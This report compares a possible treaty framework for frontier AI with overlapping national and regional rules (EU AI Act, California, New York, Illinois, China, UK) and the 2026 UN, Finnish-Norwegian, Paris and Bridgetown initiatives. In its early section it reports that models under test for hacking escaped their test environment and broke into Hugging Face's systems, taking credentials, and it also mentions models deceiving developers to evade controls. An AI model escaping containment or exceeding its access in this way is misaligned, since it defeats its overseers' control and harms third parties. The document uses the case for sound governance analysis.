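# Treaty frameworks for frontier AI and their relation to national and regional rules

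## What a treaty foundation for AI rules would mean

A treaty framework for frontier AI would be an international agreement in which states accept common duties about the most capable AI systems. The European Union already regulates these systems through its AI Act, other countries have their own laws or policies, and the same model often falls under several of them at once. A treaty could in principle give these rules a common foundation. In early December 2026, there was no UN treaty on frontier AI, only calls to begin discussing a framework. Anyone judging the idea therefore has to reason from the general law of treaties and from agreements on other subjects.

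"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can write, program and analyse documents, while a narrower one might only read X-rays. A system adds the software that lets a model act. An AI agent, for instance, can run commands on a computer for hours without a person approving each step. Today's frontier model will probably be ordinary in a year or two, so a treaty that named particular models would soon be out of date.

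### Why borders matter

Only a few countries host frontier developers, but these developers' models can be used over the internet and can do harm almost anywhere. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal for limits on AI, lists engineered pandemics among AI's dangers, and a pathogen designed with a model's help would not stay in the developer's country.

A smaller case happened in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose models were responsible, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials.

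An incident that began in an American company's own test drew in officials in Brussels within weeks. European Commission officials told journalists that OpenAI had informed them before the incident became public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia*. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, later asked for much more information. The act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so some experts thought it did not apply, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which draws on a Euronews report. A Commission official said the act does apply if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable under the act but warn that future ones may not be.

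A treaty could settle some of this beforehand by fixing who must report what, and to whom. It may not be the only way, since OpenAI told Brussels without one. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called global cooperation on AI risks "indispensable", but most forms of cooperation are looser than a treaty.

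### How a state takes on a treaty duty

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or with international organisations, that binds its parties under international law. The main rules about treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is itself an example of a treaty. According to an encyclopedia entry on the convention, states signed it on 23 May 1969, and it took effect on 27 January 1980, after the required 35 ratifications. By February 2026 it had 118 parties.

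**Signature** is usually not enough to bind a state. According to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency, signing a treaty that requires ratification shows only that the state is willing to continue the process, but the state must also refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A government that signed an AI testing treaty would not have to test anything yet. But if it then passed a law forbidding outside evaluators to examine models, the other signatories would have good grounds for complaint.

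**Ratification** is the act by which a state agrees to be legally bound by a treaty. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) describes the usual steps for a UN treaty: the state signs, follows the procedure its constitution requires, and sends a formal document to the UN Secretary-General. If a president signed an AI treaty but the senate never voted on it, the country would remain a signatory without becoming a party. States that did not sign can still accede, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Accession is common. The Vienna Convention has 45 signatories and 118 parties, so at least 73 of its parties never signed it.

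**Entry into force** is the moment a treaty becomes binding on the states that have accepted it, often once a set number of them have ratified it. The Vienna Convention needed thirty-five ratifications, which took more than ten years. A delay that long matters for AI, because ten years before the attack on Hugging Face, nothing much like the models involved existed. Negotiators can require fewer ratifications so that the treaty starts earlier, but it might then take effect without any state that hosts a frontier developer.

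A **reservation** is a statement by which a state, on joining a treaty, excludes or alters the effect of particular provisions for itself. For example, a state might accept independent testing of commercial models but exclude models that its armed forces use. According to a UN glossary reprinted in WUNRN's *Terms for UN Member State Treaty Actions, as RESERVATIONS* (2013), a reservation must not be incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and the treaty itself may prohibit reservations or allow only certain kinds. A reservation against all testing would presumably not be allowed if the treaty's purpose was testing. Whether the military exclusion would be allowed is less clear, and would depend largely on the wording.

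Here, a **protocol** means a binding agreement subsidiary to a treaty, though SPREP (2025), the Pacific island states' environment programme, notes that the word covers several kinds of instrument. The Samoa Ombudsman points out that an optional protocol must be ratified separately. A state could therefore join a framework convention on AI, which would set general duties and leave the details for later, without joining a protocol on incident reporting.

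**Soft law** means declarations, codes and standards that guide conduct but are not legally binding. Their titles can be misleading. The World Charter for Nature of 1982 is a resolution of the UN General Assembly, and SPREP classes it as one, though its name suggests a treaty.

A recent example for frontier AI is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Alexander Stubb of Finland and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, launched on 21 September with the backing of 22 political leaders in all. It calls for companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" and for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The statement is not legally binding, despite the word "mandatory". It creates no agency or testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call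 for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the initial list. It also leaves "frontier AI" undefined, whereas a treaty imposing duties would almost certainly need to define the term. However, leaders could endorse the statement without a ratification vote at home, and others can still add their names.

### Consent, and the excuse a party cannot use

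A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state (one that is not a party) without that state's consent. For obligations, Article 35 also requires the third state to accept them expressly and in writing. So if 150 countries ratified a treaty on frontier AI and the United States did not, the American government would have no obligations under it, no matter how many of the relevant companies operate from its territory.

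The Vienna Convention illustrates a partial exception to the rule that a treaty binds only the states that join it. Much of the Convention restates customary international law, meaning practice that states already follow as a matter of legal duty. For that reason, LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* suggests that it "arguably" binds even states that never joined. A first treaty on frontier AI would have little or no such custom behind it, so its rules would be new and would bind only the states that chose to join.

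Once a state joins a treaty, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 requires it to perform the treaty in good faith. Article 27 adds that a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to do so. A government that ratifies an AI treaty and then cannot get the necessary bill through parliament therefore cannot use the failed vote as a defence against the other parties. Article 27 allows one narrow exception, through Article 46, for a state whose consent was invalid because it manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties.

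Article 27 governs only what a state may argue against other states. It does not repeal a domestic statute that conflicts with the treaty, so a national judge may have to keep applying that statute even while the country is in breach of the treaty. Each country's constitution determines whether a treaty overrides its statutes.

### Three meanings of "foundation"

People who want a treaty to be the foundation of AI rules can mean different things. In the strongest sense, the treaty is **superior law** and prevails over national or regional rules that conflict with it. This comes closest to a constitution for AI. A weaker and more familiar arrangement is a **common floor**, where the treaty sets minimum duties that each party meets through its own law and may exceed. The weakest is a **shared reference**, a set of common definitions, tests and reporting formats that states may use without being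 bound. Even a shared reference would be some change from overlapping regimes in which none ranks above the rest.

Suppose an international text provides that someone other than the developer must test each new frontier model before its public release, with enough access to find dangerous abilities. One participating country has no such rule in its national law, and a developer there releases a new frontier model without the test.

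If a country ranks treaties above its national law, a court or regulator there could rely on a treaty that requires testing to stop the release of an untested model. But this ranking matters only when the two conflict, as they do if national law gives developers a right to release untested models or forbids regulators to ask for a test. A national law that merely omits testing does not conflict with the treaty, because a developer can comply with both. To cover this more common case, the treaty would also need wording that applies directly to developers, and the constitution would have to let courts use it.

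Under a common floor, the government has breached the treaty because it owed the other parties a testing rule and never made one, but the developer has broken no law. The other parties can complain, and under Article 27 the government can't defend itself by saying that national law doesn't require tests. Any further remedy depends on the treaty. A neighbouring country might require a government licence as well as a test. The two countries would still have different laws, and a developer working in both would have to meet the stricter law to release in the neighbouring country.

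A text that served as a shared reference would only recommend testing, so nobody would be in breach for not testing. It would define an independent test and set out how evaluators should report the results, and countries could use that material or ignore it. When a developer did have a model tested, regulators elsewhere could read the report in a familiar format and might decide not to repeat the work.

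A treaty that serves as a shared reference is weaker than one that overrides national law, but it can influence states that have not consented to it. A state that refuses to ratify can still copy the treaty's definitions into its own legislation, or its companies can follow the treaty's test because their customers want it. This could matter a good deal for an agreement that the United States or China might not join.

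A treaty could serve more than one of these purposes. For example, it could set a floor for testing and offer reporting formats only as a reference. If the treaty allows reservations, a duty that is a floor for most parties would be only a reference for a party that had opted out of it.

A treaty's legal strength also doesn't determine what it covers. The July attack took place during an internal evaluation, and one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release publicly. A duty to test models before release would not have applied to that prototype, even if the duty took precedence over other laws.

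Governments would give up the most control if the treaty were superior law, less if it were a common floor, and very little if it were a shared reference. Without the states that have the most to lose from a strong treaty, there may be little for it to regulate, which gives those states influence over its terms. The remaining question is whether a framework agreement could serve any of these three purposes for frontier AI, and for whom.

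## The national and regional rules that already overlap

Most of the binding law on frontier AI comes from the European Union and the American states of California, New York and Illinois. China regulates AI services offered to its public, and Britain tests frontier models without a statute. A treaty would have to accommodate all of these, so it matters how far they already agree.

### The European Union

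The AI Act of 2024 places duties on developers of general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use them, and adds a stricter tier for models with "systemic risk". A model belongs in that tier if it has high-impact capabilities. These are hard to measure, so Article 51 presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps used to measure computation. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

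Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

A code of practice details how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, and its safety chapter covers risks ranging from major accidents to loss of control. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code binds only the companies that sign it. The EU has since amended the act to remove the Commission's power to give a code general validity, and no official technical standard for general-purpose models exists yet. A company that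 hasn't signed must still meet the Article 55 duties and show in some other way that it does.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, this maximum is far higher than any penalty an American state can seek.

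### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. Developers whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before are classed as "large" and have heavier duties.

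A large developer's main duty is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds to them, and how it uses outside assessors. The company must choose its own danger thresholds because the state doesn't set them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

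SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation.

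Two further California laws of 2026 cover outside assessment of AI. SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI models and systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which analysed the bill before its final amendments, called these organisations "super-auditors" that could judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. As these sources describe them, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor or verification organisation.

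New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments replaced the compute test for a large developer with California's revenue figure. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million. Among the remaining differences, Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* lists a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, a new supervisory office in the Department of Financial Services with power to make rules, and the absence of the whistleblower protection that California provides. Large developers must also register with the department every two years and share the cost of running the scheme.

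Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third such state law, and it goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit. The audits start on 1 January 2028, and penalties match New York's, according to *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026). The version that the state senate passed, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's transparency rules. The auditor does not have to test the model, so a company that followed its own framework could pass even if its model were dangerous.

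### Washington and the states

By early October 2026 Congress had passed no statute specifically regulating frontier developers, and the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary. The main federal action on the state laws was an executive order of 11 December 2025. It directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot itself repeal a state statute, so the state laws remain in force until an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling overrides them. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act three months after the order.

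The states have prepared for a federal law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California and New York can each accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois's text allows compliance with a federal rule to replace compliance with the whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. When Davis Polk reviewed the New York law in 2026, there was no federal incident-reporting standard for the states to accept.

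These clauses refer to federal laws, regulations and guidance, but not to treaties or foreign laws. A treaty on incident reporting would therefore probably not count in California until the federal government made it a federal rule. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), shows that states could also recognize foreign rules. As introduced in February, it would shield developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published safety documents. It would treat a developer that agreed to be bound by EU safety requirements as having met the publication condition.

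### China and the United Kingdom

China has no compute threshold for frontier models. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content, some visible to users and some embedded in the file's metadata. Penalties come mainly from older laws on cybersecurity and data, and regulators can order a provider to suspend its service.

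The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. They would not apply to a Beijing laboratory that trained a model larger than any in California but kept it in-house, though other Chinese laws might. China's filing system is good at controlling which AI services reach the public and what content they produce, but it was designed for a different purpose from SB 53's reports on internal use.

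Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and for the strength of their safeguards, and may know more about these models than most regulators do. But Schwab and colleagues note that it has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. It cannot make a developer change a model after a bad result, and developers face no fine for refusing to take part.

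### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments would join a treaty as users of models built elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty "middle powers", meaning jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer. The sample consists of the European Union and nineteen countries, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The study used California's 10²⁶ compute threshold to decide which jurisdictions host a frontier developer. France and Canada are just inside the sample because the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere fall below that threshold on estimated compute.

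The team read only the official texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. A document was in scope if it defined its subject as general-purpose AI or a recognised part of it, such as generative AI, or if it responded to risks specific to such models. Any provision on loss of control, or on AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, counted automatically. The team left out defence, national security and voluntary promises by companies.

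They then looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities (and monitoring for breaches), and reporting serious incidents. Where a full search found nothing, they recorded a confirmed absence to distinguish countries without a rule from countries nobody had checked. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, which makes the overlap a weaker basis for a treaty. Of the 101 documents in scope, 59 never defined the models they were meant to govern. Evaluation is the area closest to the testing duty that treaty advocates want, but only six of its 136 provisions were in binding law. Self-assessment was the most common evaluation method, appearing in 90 of the 136.

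South Africa had no provision in scope. The team searched its statutes, guidance and strategies, and the only candidate was a draft national AI policy that the government withdrew in April 2026. A general South African law on fraud or data protection may well cover harm done with a model, but it would be out of scope. The Council of Europe's AI convention was also out of scope because it deals with AI systems in general.

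Jurisdictions write different rules even for the same danger. For example, the following four address loss of control but share no threshold. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates say AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales asks government agencies about limits on self-replication and about kill switches. India's guidelines call for a human to approve critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code commits its signatories not to proceed in certain circumstances.

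Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act, which they acknowledge helps explain why the EU covers them most completely. They chose the sample by judgement, so the percentages don't describe the world as a whole. The paper also contradicts itself on South Korea. Its abstract says that only the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers, while a later section says that Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act does too. Either way, such duties are rare outside the countries where the frontier developers are based.

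### Where the thresholds fall

The table shows what brings a developer or a model under each set of rules.

| Rules | Training compute | Revenue | Capability or other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | None | High-impact capabilities; the Commission can designate a model |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | None in the statute; large developers set their own thresholds |
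| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | As in California |
| China, generative AI measures | None | None | Public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people |
| United Kingdom | None | None | None; companies submit models by agreement |

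The EU's act presumes that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, because that is three times its threshold. The developer must therefore meet the Article 55 duties as soon as it puts the model on the European market. The same amount of compute is less than a third of California's threshold. California, New York and Illinois do not class the model as a frontier model, so their laws do not require its developer to publish a report on it or to notify the state if the model causes a disaster.

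The model could cross the compute threshold later, because SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the original run. If the developer used another 8 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the duties would begin. SB 53's whistleblower rules are wider than the rest of the act, since they protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any general model. If the company had already trained a larger model, its safety staff would be protected when reporting such a danger from this one.

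California and the EU also differ in how they treat developers with little revenue. Suppose a well-funded new company with almost no sales trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. California requires it to publish a basic report and to notify the state of critical incidents. But SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large developers, a category that depends on revenue, so the Attorney General could not use that penalty against the company if it ignored both duties. The EU's systemic-risk tier has no revenue test, so the company would have the same duties there as Google.

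### Duplication, conflict and gaps

Lawyers disagree about how messy the overlap is. Levi and colleagues call the American part an "emerging patchwork", while DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have effectively created a national standard. DWT seems closer to the truth about the duties themselves. The three laws share compute and revenue thresholds and define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, and one well-written framework should satisfy them all. The laws differ mostly in how they are administered. From 2027 a large developer will have to register in New York every two years and in Illinois every year, pay towards the costs of both schemes, and report to a different agency in each state.

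Suppose that in 2027 a large developer loses control of a frontier model and someone is injured. The developer would have 72 hours to notify New York and Illinois, and 15 days to notify California. It may also have to tell the EU's AI Office without undue delay. If it wrote one full report within 72 hours, it could send much the same text to all three states. The European report would probably need more work, because SB 53's "critical safety incident" has no direct counterpart in the AI Act, as Schwab and colleagues note from a comparison by Gomez and colleagues (2026). A common reporting format could save some effort even if it were not binding.

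Conflicts, where obeying one law means breaking another, are much harder to find. Different deadlines don't conflict, because a developer that meets the shortest one meets them all. DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California makes developers publish information that the EU wants sent to regulators, but a company can do both. Chinese content rules could clash with what users elsewhere expect from a model, but a developer can offer a different version in China. Washington and the states disagree about who may regulate, but no federal rule forbids what SB 53 requires.

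California's SB 53 could conflict with foreign law in at least one way. It lets a developer redact parts of a published document to protect trade secrets or American national security, or to comply with federal or state law, but it doesn't mention foreign law. If another country made it illegal to publish some finding about a model, a developer might have to break either that country's law or California's, unless one of the other grounds for redaction applied. More conflicts may appear once agencies write detailed rules, which New York's new office has yet to do. So far, though, contradictory laws can't be the main argument for a treaty.

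The case for a treaty rests better on the gaps in these rules. The July breach of Hugging Face is a good test because it was a real break-in with no reported injuries. Under SB 53, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it is on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. So OpenAI may well have had no duty to report the breach to California, though some lawyers think it had to report it to the EU. Gomez and colleagues also found that neither California nor the EU requires reports of near misses or has a way to add up related incidents that are each too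 small to count.

The largest gap is in testing. None of these laws clearly requires someone other than the developer to test every new frontier model before release, as the previous section's example did. The EU makes developers evaluate their models but does not require outside evaluation. Illinois will require an outside party, but only to check compliance with its transparency rules. California's verification scheme and Britain's institute could supply independent tests, but only to companies that agree to them. A treaty that made such testing its minimum standard would require new law almost everywhere, including in places that already regulate frontier AI.

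Some parts of a treaty could spread more easily. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, taking account of international standards. The Governor of California (2025) highlighted this feature when he signed the law. If countries agreed on a better definition of a frontier model than one based on 10²⁶ operations, California's legislature could adopt it without waiting for the United States to ratify a treaty.

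## The UN process and its rivals in 2026

Governments that wanted common terms for frontier AI in 2026 had several initiatives to choose from, though very little in them is legally binding. The United Nations opened a forum for all its members in July. In the autumn, Finland and Norway launched one appeal, France launched a second, and the UN and Barbados launched a third. The United States and China each promoted their own arrangements and also began talking to each other.

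### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence for the UN's members. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its first report in July. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lagged behind.

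The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence. The panel therefore reports that agents are outpacing the means of control, but does not say whether governments should make developers submit to outside testing. This could help in treaty talks, since negotiators who disagree about rules may still accept the same description of the problem.

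Governments discuss such findings in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, brought together all 193 UN member states, companies, academics and civil society groups. Earlier forums were much narrower, and in a concept note for the Dialogue's launch, the UN (2025) counted 118 countries that had no part in any prominent international initiative on AI governance. The United States took part at working level, with a White House science adviser who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

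Safety was one of the session's four themes. In the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments' top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and oversee AI themselves. Most other groups ranked safety first. A treaty that offered poorer countries only duties and inspections would probably disappoint many of the governments whose ratification it needed.

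Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make rules that bind states. The panel has a three-year term, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. A two-day session would be far too short to negotiate a treaty, so governments would have to set up separate talks.

The Dialogue could still produce something useful without binding anyone. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a roadmap whose first annex would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. But Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which some experts thought, after Geneva, that the talks had stayed abstract and saw no clear path forward.

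### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Besides independent testing and a possible UN institution, the Call for Control of 21 September asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. In the text published by the President of Finland, the institution would also bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

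A capability threshold is a measured level of ability that triggers a duty. For example, if testers found that a new model could shut down a power grid without human help, the institution might convene an urgent meeting of its members. The call leaves open which abilities would count, who would measure them, and what the member states could do about the model once they met.

The original 22 signatures represented 20 states and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. By late November the total reached 32 states and the Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, which draws on remarks by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies. This is fast growth for two months, but signing requires little of a leader. South Africa's president was among the first to sign, although the middle-power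 survey found no rules for general-purpose models in his country. It's hard to infer from his signature whether South Africa would ratify a treaty with the same content.

### The Paris Call

France held its own meeting in Paris on 9 November, where, unlike in the Finnish-Norwegian effort, companies signed too. ABC Color reported that about fifty people took part, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. The resulting Paris Call for AI security is a declaration open to further signatures.

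Its most concrete commitments concern testing. Governments, developers and researchers agreed to set up a common framework for evaluating models, using an existing international network for the science of AI measurement. The tests would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and on loss of control. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

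Developers also promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to stop them. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, and they promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The promise on liability would be the hardest to keep through a declaration alone, because an injured person needs a law to rely on in court.

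Attendance in Paris was broader than the list of first signatories to the Finnish-Norwegian call. The British and Japanese leaders attended, as did the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. ABC Color's report lists attendees but not signatories, so Bessent's presence does not show that the United States accepted the text. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron two weeks later put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and argued that market access should depend on agreeing to the principles.

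### Bridgetown and the request for a framework

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres told reporters there that the world needs "a common foundation for AI safety", dpa-AFX reported. According to Arab News, he used his address to ask states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by independent and credible oversight.

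According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, he wants countries to share safety measures and test models in similar ways. The foundation would also include clear standards, safeguards and minimum rules on transparency, and independent bodies would evaluate and oversee the most advanced models. Every country would get help to put all this into practice.

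Most of this could go into a treaty, but Gill said before the summit that the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation. In an interview with Mark Leon Goldberg, he said countries could make different choices while sharing features such as comparable evaluations, common terminology, and openness about serious incidents and near misses. Guterres likewise said he did not assume a one-size-fits-all model, according to WAM (2026). The "common foundation" is therefore closest to a shared reference.

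Independent oversight is harder to fit into that description. Without a treaty, an overseer would have to rely on national laws or, like Britain's AI Security Institute, on developers' consent. If Guterres wants an overseer that developers can't turn away, binding law will eventually be necessary, either in a treaty or in each country's statutes.

The hosts also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, as it is named in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The call urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes it as a political appeal with no firm funding commitments. Guterres has proposed a capacity-building fund with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the text names no donors.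 The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome and left military AI off the agenda. Talks on autonomous weapons continue separately in Geneva.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted more than common terminology. She said that if an AI company's agent hacked a bank in Barbados, the company should pay, and that her government should be able to switch off its access to a model in an emergency. Barbados could write a shut-off right into its own purchase contracts if sellers agreed. Making a foreign company pay would be harder, because even if a Barbadian court ruled for the bank, the company's assets might all be abroad. A treaty could help by requiring other countries to enforce such rulings.

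Guterres's term ends in December 2026, before his deadline for states. He said he would press the matter on his successor, whom the UN had not yet chosen when he spoke, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. Gill pointed to three meetings in 2027 that could advance the idea: the second Global Dialogue in May, a Swiss summit on AI in June, and a G20 summit in Manchester in December. Only the Dialogue includes all UN members, and the G20 summit would come after the deadline.

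### Washington's objection

The clearest opposition to a common framework has come from the United States. At a summit in Delhi in February, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The United States still signed the summit's declaration, which contained voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments to regulate. It had refused to sign the previous year's declaration, arguing that regulation could hold back innovation.

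Kratsios made a similar argument in September at the UN Security Council's first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Security Council matters because its decisions can bind every UN member without a new treaty. But the United States and China can each veto those decisions, and the September meeting was only a briefing.

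Washington objects to rules or institutions that might constrain American developers from outside, but evidently not to discussing AI safety or even signing texts about it. Its domestic policy also relies mostly on voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Officials choose the models through a classified process, so other countries could hardly copy the definition of which models are covered.

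The White House accord of September is another voluntary arrangement, a code of conduct on AI safety. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The external audit seems similar to the independent evaluation that Guterres wants, but a company that violated the code would face no legal penalty under the accord, and other governments have no role in it.

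The United States leads Pax Silica, a group formed around a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The declaration had 24 signatories after the group's June summit. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the European Union joined that month, and three months later their leaders were among the first to sign the Finnish-Norwegian call. Governments evidently don't feel they have to choose between the two. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica members want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, which may make them cautious about pushing Washington hard on a treaty.

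### Beijing's alternative

China supports international governance of AI and wants to host some of the institutions involved. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters tentatively planned for Shanghai. A year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. China's economic planning agency also released an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance.

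Chinese officials present the organisation as a way for countries to build their own AI capability, in contrast to an exclusive club. This fits what governments told the UN they wanted most. But participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and described the launch as more about optics than clear commitments.

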